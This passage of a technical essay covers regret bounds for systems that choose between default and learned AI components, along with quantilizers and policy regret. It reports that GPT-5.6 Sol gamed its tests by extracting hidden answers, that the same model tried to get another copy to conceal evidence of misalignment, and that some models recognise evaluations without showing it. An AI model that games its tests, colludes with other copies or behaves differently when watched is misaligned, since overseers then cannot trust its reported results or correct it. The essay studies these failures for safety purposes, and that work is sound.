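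*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) shows that adversarial inputs can defeat a cascade's deferral decision. A bound based on calibration gives no protection against them, because an attacker can choose prompts unlike those in the calibration set.

Each calibration case also needs a correct label. For a judge of human preferences, the majority's choice is correct by definition, but for a medical question, someone has to know the right answer. If an operator saved effort by using the default's answers as labels, the procedure would bound disagreement with the default instead of the error rate. Shared mistakes would count as correct, and the cheap model's correct answers would count as errors wherever the default was wrong.

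### Reusing the strong model's advice

An ordinary cascade may repeatedly escalate similar prompts to the strong model. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Inter-Cascade, in which the strong model also writes general advice for solving each escalated problem. The system stores this advice and adds the two most relevant pieces to the weak model's later prompts. The weak model was GPT-3.5 and the strong one was Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table compares the Inter-Cascade with Jung and colleagues' method.

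| Benchmark | Strong model alone | Jung's cascade | Inter-Cascade | Prompts escalated, Jung's / Inter-Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 69.4% | 66.0% | 70.4% | 59% / 31% |
| GSM-Plus | 73.6% | 52.8% | 58.3% | 46% / 32% |
| MetaMath | 79.7% | 65.2% | 71.6% | 49% / 24% |
| NASA history | 78.8% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 27% / 23% |

The Inter-Cascade was more accurate than the older cascade and cut fees by 16% to 50%. However, the strong model alone was more accurate on three of the four benchmarks, by 6 to 15 percentage points. On GSM-Symbolic, the Inter-Cascade's 70.4% accuracy excludes the nearly 10% of prompts it did not answer. Counting those as wrong reduces its accuracy to about 64%, below the default's.

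The formal guarantee is very weak in these tests. Wu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 or 0.7 for the weak model, so the bound holds with only 40% or 30% probability. On two benchmarks, the bound also allows a 60% error rate among the answers the weak model keeps.

Adding advice also changes the weak model's behaviour after calibration. A theorem in the paper shows that the bound improves, under the assumption that the advice leads the weak model to keep more answers and make fewer errors. Extra text can lower the weak model's accuracy, which on NASA history was 65% for the model alone and 28% when the system added similar questions and answers without the general advice.

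### Why deeper cascades add little

A designer could add more models between the cheapest and the strongest. Bouchard (2026) tested this in *Is Escalation Worth It?* with eight models, five benchmarks and nine ways of scoring confidence. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

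The reason lies in what the confidence score measures. Escalation helps only when the current model is wrong and the next one is right. For two models, Bouchard derives the average gain over escalating the same share of prompts at random:

gain = a(1 − a)(A − ½) − b(1 − b)(B − ½)

Here a and b are the accuracies of the current and the next model. A is the probability that a prompt the current model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong, and B is the same for the next model. (This measure is known as AUROC. A value of ½ is no better than chance.)

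Suppose a is 70%, b is 90% and A is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the next model's mistakes, B is ½ and the gain is 6.3 percentage points. If the score mostly reflects how hard the prompt is for any model, B may also be 0.8, and the gain then falls to 3.6 points because the system escalates many prompts that the next model also gets wrong.

Bouchard confirmed this with simulated scores. When A was 0.9 and the score reflected only the current model's mistakes, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared between models.

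### Predicting success from a model's activations

A router could also use a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while reading the prompt. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether a model would solve a mathematics or coding problem. They report that routing with these probes matched the best single model on the MATH benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

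When GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's predictions got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still there. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the reliability of these predictions, rather than the routing rule, limits how well routing works. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

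### When users can try again or leave

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with routing built in. An efficient model handles most prompts, and a second model that reasons for longer handles the difficult ones (Mahmood, *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, 2026).

Mahmood uses game theory to study how users might respond to such a system. After a failed answer, the user can try again or give up. Each attempt uses the provider's computing time and makes the user wait, and the provider also incurs a loss when a user gives up.

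A model that is cheap per answer can be expensive per solved task. If a standard model costs 1 cent per answer and succeeds 10% of the time, a user who retries until it succeeds costs the provider 10 cents on average. A reasoning model that costs 5 cents per answer and succeeds 80% of the time costs about 6 cents per solved task. Regret measured on single answers doesn't capture this difference or the user's wasted time.

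The provider's choices also affect whether the user stays. Suppose a solved task is worth 10 minutes to the user. The standard model takes 1 minute and succeeds 5% of the time, so each attempt leaves the user half a minute worse off on average. The reasoning model takes 4 minutes and succeeds 60% of the time, so each attempt leaves the user 2 minutes better off on average. In Mahmood's model, the user gives up after the first failure unless the provider escalates at least 13% of failed attempts to the reasoning model.

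The provider usually does best by sending the task to one model without escalating it, but the user might prefer a different model. If the provider loses little when users leave, it can profit from slowing its models down so that people use them less. These results come from a mathematical model that assumes users know the routing policy and each language model's chance of success. Mahmood notes that a real interface may not reveal them.

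## Mismeasured losses and components that react to being selected

A regret bound limits the losses a system records, which may differ from the real ones. Most of the bounds so far also assume that a component's losses do not depend on how the selector treats it. Learned components can violate both assumptions.

### When the recorded loss is too low

Suppose a selector chooses between two programs that write code, a default and a learned component, and the system records a loss of 1 whenever the code fails a set of hidden tests. The default fails on 40% of tasks. The learned component correctly solves 50%, and on another 20% it passes by finding out the tests' expected answers. Its recorded loss is 0.3 per task and its real loss is 0.5, so the system under-records the loss by d = 0.2.

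If the selector uses the learned component in m rounds, then

real regret = measured regret + d × m

With a recorded advantage of 0.1 per round, (A,B)-Prod uses the learned component in about 7,240 of 10,000 rounds. Its measured regret to the default is −724, so the limit of 1.39 still holds for the recorded losses. But the component's real loss is 0.2 higher than recorded in each round it is used, so the real regret is −724 + 0.2 × 7,240 = 724. If a component's recorded loss only equals the default's and a selector uses it in every round, measured regret is zero and real regret is dT, or 2,000 here. An equal error for both components would cancel out.

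The operator could check some of the learned component's work by hand. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 random checks estimate d to within about 0.043 with probability 95%, which leaves real regret uncertain by up to 430 over 10,000 rounds. Reducing this uncertainty to 10 would take 1.8 million checks by the same inequality, far more than the 10,000 rounds, so the operator would have to check nearly every round.

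In practice, the scoring rule can change a result by a large factor. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests.

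| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Even the lowest depends on how much cheating METR detected, because an undetected attempt counts as a success under all three rules. METR also believes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an estimate of d from one set-up may not hold in another.

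### Limiting costs that nobody records

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The system's score leaves out the harm a crash would do. In 2016, Jessica Taylor published a solution, an agent called a quantilizer.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions that careful people would take. It ranks the actions by their score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of those actions. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best-scoring 1% of what those people would do.

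Let P(a) be the trusted probability of action a and P′(a) the quantilizer's. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives all other actions a probability of zero. (If several actions tie at the boundary, it includes only part of their probability.) Therefore

P′(a) ≤ P(a) / q  for every action a

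Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σₐ P′(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ P(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected loss is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If trusted people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 decisions. This bound holds even if nobody has measured the loss or thought of it in advance.

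No other method can give the same protection as quantilization and achieve a higher expected score. If a method picks some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does, all the hidden loss could come from that action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that agents that maximise a weighted sum of score and similarity to people can have this problem. They may still settle on a single action that people would almost never take, and then their hidden loss has no limit.

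Best-of-n sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers, has a similar bound. The system draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, so the probability of any answer rises by a factor of at most n, and so does any expected loss. With n = 100, the factor is 100, as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

A larger n also makes it more likely that some answers score well for the wrong reasons. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of such methods, real quality first rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the problem to scores that are accurate only for typical answers, and subtracts a penalty when the score is uncertain.

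### When harm takes several steps

Suppose a robot adds one chemical to a tank at each of three steps. Trusted workers choose from many chemicals, and at each step they have a 1% chance of picking a particular one, independently of the other steps. These three chemicals are each safe alone but explode together, so the workers cause an explosion with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each choice separately. If the dangerous chemical has the best score at each step, the quantilizer picks all three with certainty, and the tank explodes. Each step multiplies the risk by 100, for a total factor of a million. In general, m separate choices can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by (1/q)^m. With q = 0.5, 20 choices can multiply it by about a million.

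To keep the total factor at 100 over 20 choices, q must be about 0.79 at each step, so the agent can exclude only the worst-scoring 21% of actions. Alternatively, it can rank complete plans and pick from the top 1%. The factor is then 100 for the whole plan, but the agent needs a trusted distribution over complete plans and must commit to a plan before seeing what happens.

The factor doesn't compound if the total harm is the sum of the harms at each step and choices at one step don't affect the next. If each of 20 unrelated decisions has an expected harm of at most 100 times the workers', the total expected harm is also at most 100 times theirs.

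*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that gets false reward readings in some states. Suppose 100 states appear to give high rewards, and at most five of those readings are false. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random and stays there has at most a 5% chance of picking a state with a false reading. An agent that always goes to the state with the highest reading may pick a false one every time. The bound can be much weaker if the agent can't stay in one state, because it may spend most of its time travelling between high-reward states.

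### Objections to quantilizers

The proof requires a hidden cost that is never negative. But trusted people's actions may have hidden benefits that offset the harm. Suppose 99% of their actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden cost of 99, so the average is zero. If the harmful 1% have the best scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only from them and incurs a hidden cost of 99 each time.

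Carey proves that if hidden effects can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating people or maximising the score. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the same results, argues that an AI system with a fully general, autonomous task is in the unlimited case, because even ordinary actions can have large and distant consequences. It leaves open whether some narrower tasks satisfy the condition. For those tasks, doing somewhat better than people would have to be enough, and the system would have to avoid making rare, very large benefits less frequent.

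Operators also rarely have the trusted distribution itself. They have a model that imitates it, and the model may give a small probability to something that people would never do. If that probability is one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it 1% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies this problem for agents that must stay close to a learned imitator. It proposes a pessimistic imitator that asks for help, as the agents with mentors do. Any policy within a set distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the real person. However, the imitator can be so cautious that no policy qualifies, and a person may have to remain available to help indefinitely.

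Drawing samples is a workable way to build a quantilizer for moderate values of q, but q = 0.000001 requires about a million samples to get one action from the top fraction. A contributor to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a pinball player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better real results than those agents. But only one quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation. It controlled a hopping robot and used q = 0.01, or about 38 of the 3,835 recorded runs. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of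 the three tasks whose hidden costs satisfied the theorem's condition. The abstract's claim that quantilizers outperformed the baselines on these tasks is therefore too favourable.

### Policy regret

Even if a system records every loss correctly, its earlier choices may affect later losses. A customer who gets a bad answer from the learned component may stop trusting the service, so the default later does worse with that customer. Ordinary regret compares the system with the default only from that point on, so it leaves out the harm that the earlier choice did to the default's performance.

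Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a measure that includes this effect. Let ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the loss in round t when the system has chosen a₁, …, aₜ. For a default d, the two measures are

ordinary regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, d)

policy regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(d, …, d)

Ordinary regret compares the system's loss in each round with the loss the default would have had in that round, after the system's own past choices. Policy regret compares the system with a run that used the default from the beginning, much like regret on separate states in the work on mentors. The two are equal if earlier choices cannot change the default's losses. For example, the default solver may take 10 seconds on a SAT formula regardless of what ran before.

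When the environment adapts to the learner, ordinary regret can reward bad behaviour. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action that makes every option lose 1 in the next round, then keeps repeating it. Its ordinary regret stops growing because every alternative appears just as bad in each round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation in this setting.

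No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment with unlimited memory. Any algorithm takes some action y in the first round with probability p > 0. Suppose the environment gives a loss of 0 in that round. If the first action was y, every later loss is 1, whatever the algorithm does. Otherwise, every later loss is 0. The algorithm's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always taking a different action would give a loss of 0. Its policy regret therefore grows in proportion to T, although its ordinary regret is zero.

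A system that always uses the default has no policy regret relative to it. But if the first use of the learned component may make every later loss equal to 1, the system faces the Heaven or Hell problem again. It can then keep its expected policy regret low only by almost never trying the component. Full feedback does not help, because the first use causes the harm.

An environment with limited memory is easier. If losses depend only on the current action and the previous m, the system can divide the run into blocks of τ rounds, use one component throughout each block, and give the learning algorithm only the average loss. At most the first m rounds of each block are affected by earlier choices. If the original algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the new one's policy regret is at most

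τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

For two components, a million rounds, m = 1 and blocks of 47 rounds, a standard bound for partial feedback limits the selector's excess loss over the best component to about 43,000, or 4% of the largest possible loss. The guarantee is no stronger for the default than for any other component.

### How much reaction COMPASS-Hedge allows

COMPASS-Hedge, which has near-constant ordinary regret to the default, makes a different assumption. Hu and colleagues let the environment remember everything but limit how strongly it reacts. Let εₜ be the largest difference that past choices and losses can make to any component's expected loss in round t. For every interval of n rounds, the assumption is

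sum of εₜ over the interval ≤ C√n

for some constant C. With C = 1, the total over 10,000 rounds can be at most 100, an average of 0.01 per round. Over a million rounds, the average can be only 0.001.

A fixed penalty for switching components violates this limit. If each switch adds 0.1 to the loss, the previous choice can change the loss by 0.1 in every round, for a total of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. The block method can still handle this case because the loss in each round depends on only one past choice.

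Under the same assumption, replacing the system's past choices with the default's changes the default's expected loss in round t by at most εₜ, so policy regret exceeds ordinary regret by at most C√T. With C = 1 and 10,000 rounds, that bound is 100. The near-constant guarantee therefore applies only to ordinary regret, and policy regret to the default can still grow like √T.

### Models that can tell when someone is testing them

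A language model can react to a selector if it detects whether it is in a test or in real use. Suppose a system promotes a component from trials to real use after good results, and the component then loses g more per round. Whether the component is on trial depends on the system's past, so εₜ can be as large as g in every round. The total, gT, stays within C√T only for T up to (C/g)². With C = 1, it exceeds this limit after 400 rounds if g = 0.05, and after 10,000 if g = 0.01.

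Recent models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 89% of the time. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. The paper treats these results as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, but this assumes that the models answered honestly. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may differ from a provider's traffic.

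A model may recognise a test without showing it in its output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activations of six open models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. But when they gave the models questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it knew it was being tested. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model stated too often that it was being tested.

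Recognising a test would break the limit only if it changed a model's behaviour, which it does not necessarily do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning a difference between contexts in how often they complied with requests. Another study it cites found that models behave much the same even when their output states that they are being tested. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested did change safety-relevant behaviour.

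So some models may meet the limit over a few thousand rounds. If each extra case of compliance counts as a loss of 1, a gap of 1% stays within the limit for 10,000 rounds when C = 1. A service that answers a million prompts would need a gap of at most 0.1%, and a study with a 1% threshold can't show that the gap is that small.

Fewer visible problems would not settle the question either. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. METR considers the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because more serious tendencies would probably have been visible too. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

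### Better in the background than in use

Full feedback gives components another opportunity to react to being selected, because a system often runs an unused component in the background to record what it would have lost. For example, the learned component might lose 0.1 less than the default in the background but 0.1 more when the system uses its answer.

At first, (A,B)-Prod receives mostly good background results, so it gives the learned component more weight. The weight stops rising when the system uses the component about half the time, because good and bad results then balance. Over 10,000 rounds, expected regret to the default is about 360, and each further 10,000 rounds adds about 500. The limit of 1.39 does not apply, because its proof assumes that a component's loss in a round is the same whether or not the system uses it.

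Because the system chooses at random, the operator can detect whether a component reacts to being selected by comparing its losses when it is selected with its losses when it runs in the background. Ignoring the background results removes the problem but leaves the system with only partial feedback. By Lattimore's result, the system can then no longer combine constant regret to the default with low regret to a better component.

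### Adding up several loss allowances

A larger system may contain several learned components, each with its own default and its own limit on regret. Suppose there are ten, each with expected regret of at most 1.39. If the system's loss is the sum of ten separate losses, and no component affects another's, the total expected regret is at most 13.9. This holds even if the components' mistakes are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Failure probabilities can also be added to get an upper bound, even if the failures are correlated. If each of ten guarantees fails with probability at most 0.1%, the chance that any of them fails is at most 1%.

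This addition can fail when components work on the same task. Suppose a default writer produces reports and a default reviewer checks them. The writer makes an error in 5% of reports, and the reviewer misses 10% of the errors, so 50 errors get through in 10,000 reports. A learned writer with the default reviewer does equally well, and so does the default writer with a learned reviewer. Separate tests therefore show no regret for either replacement. But if both learned components use the same model, the reviewer may miss every error that the writer makes. Then 500 errors get through, and regret relative to the pair of defaults is 450.

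For two components, let L(a, b) be the loss when the first is a and the second is b, and let d₁ and d₂ be their defaults. The total increase is

L(a, b) − L(d₁, d₂) = [L(a, d₂) − L(d₁, d₂)] + [L(a, b) − L(a, d₂)]

The first bracket is the increase from replacing the writer, and the second is the increase from replacing the reviewer when the learned writer is in place. The allowances can be added if the reviewer's allowance covers its use with the learned writer. An operator can therefore replace one component at a time and test each new one with all the earlier replacements in place. Ten components then need ten tests instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations, but a later update to any component can invalidate the results.

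Besides sharing mistakes, components may try to influence each other. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. A test of the reviewer alone would not include such instructions.

Learning during use doesn't always fix a bad combination. Suppose two programs exchange data in an old or a new format, and each has a selector whose default is the old one. The loss per round is 0.1 if both use the old format, 0.5 if both use the new one and 1 if they differ. Once both use the new format, either selector would raise the loss from 0.5 to 1 by returning to its default alone. Both selectors therefore have negative ordinary regret, but over 10,000 rounds the system loses 4,000 more than it would with both defaults.

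A single selector for the whole system avoids this by choosing either all the defaults or all the learned components. With (A,B)-Prod, its expected regret relative to using all the defaults is at most 1.39, provided that it receives the loss each version would have had in every round and that its earlier choices don't affect those losses.
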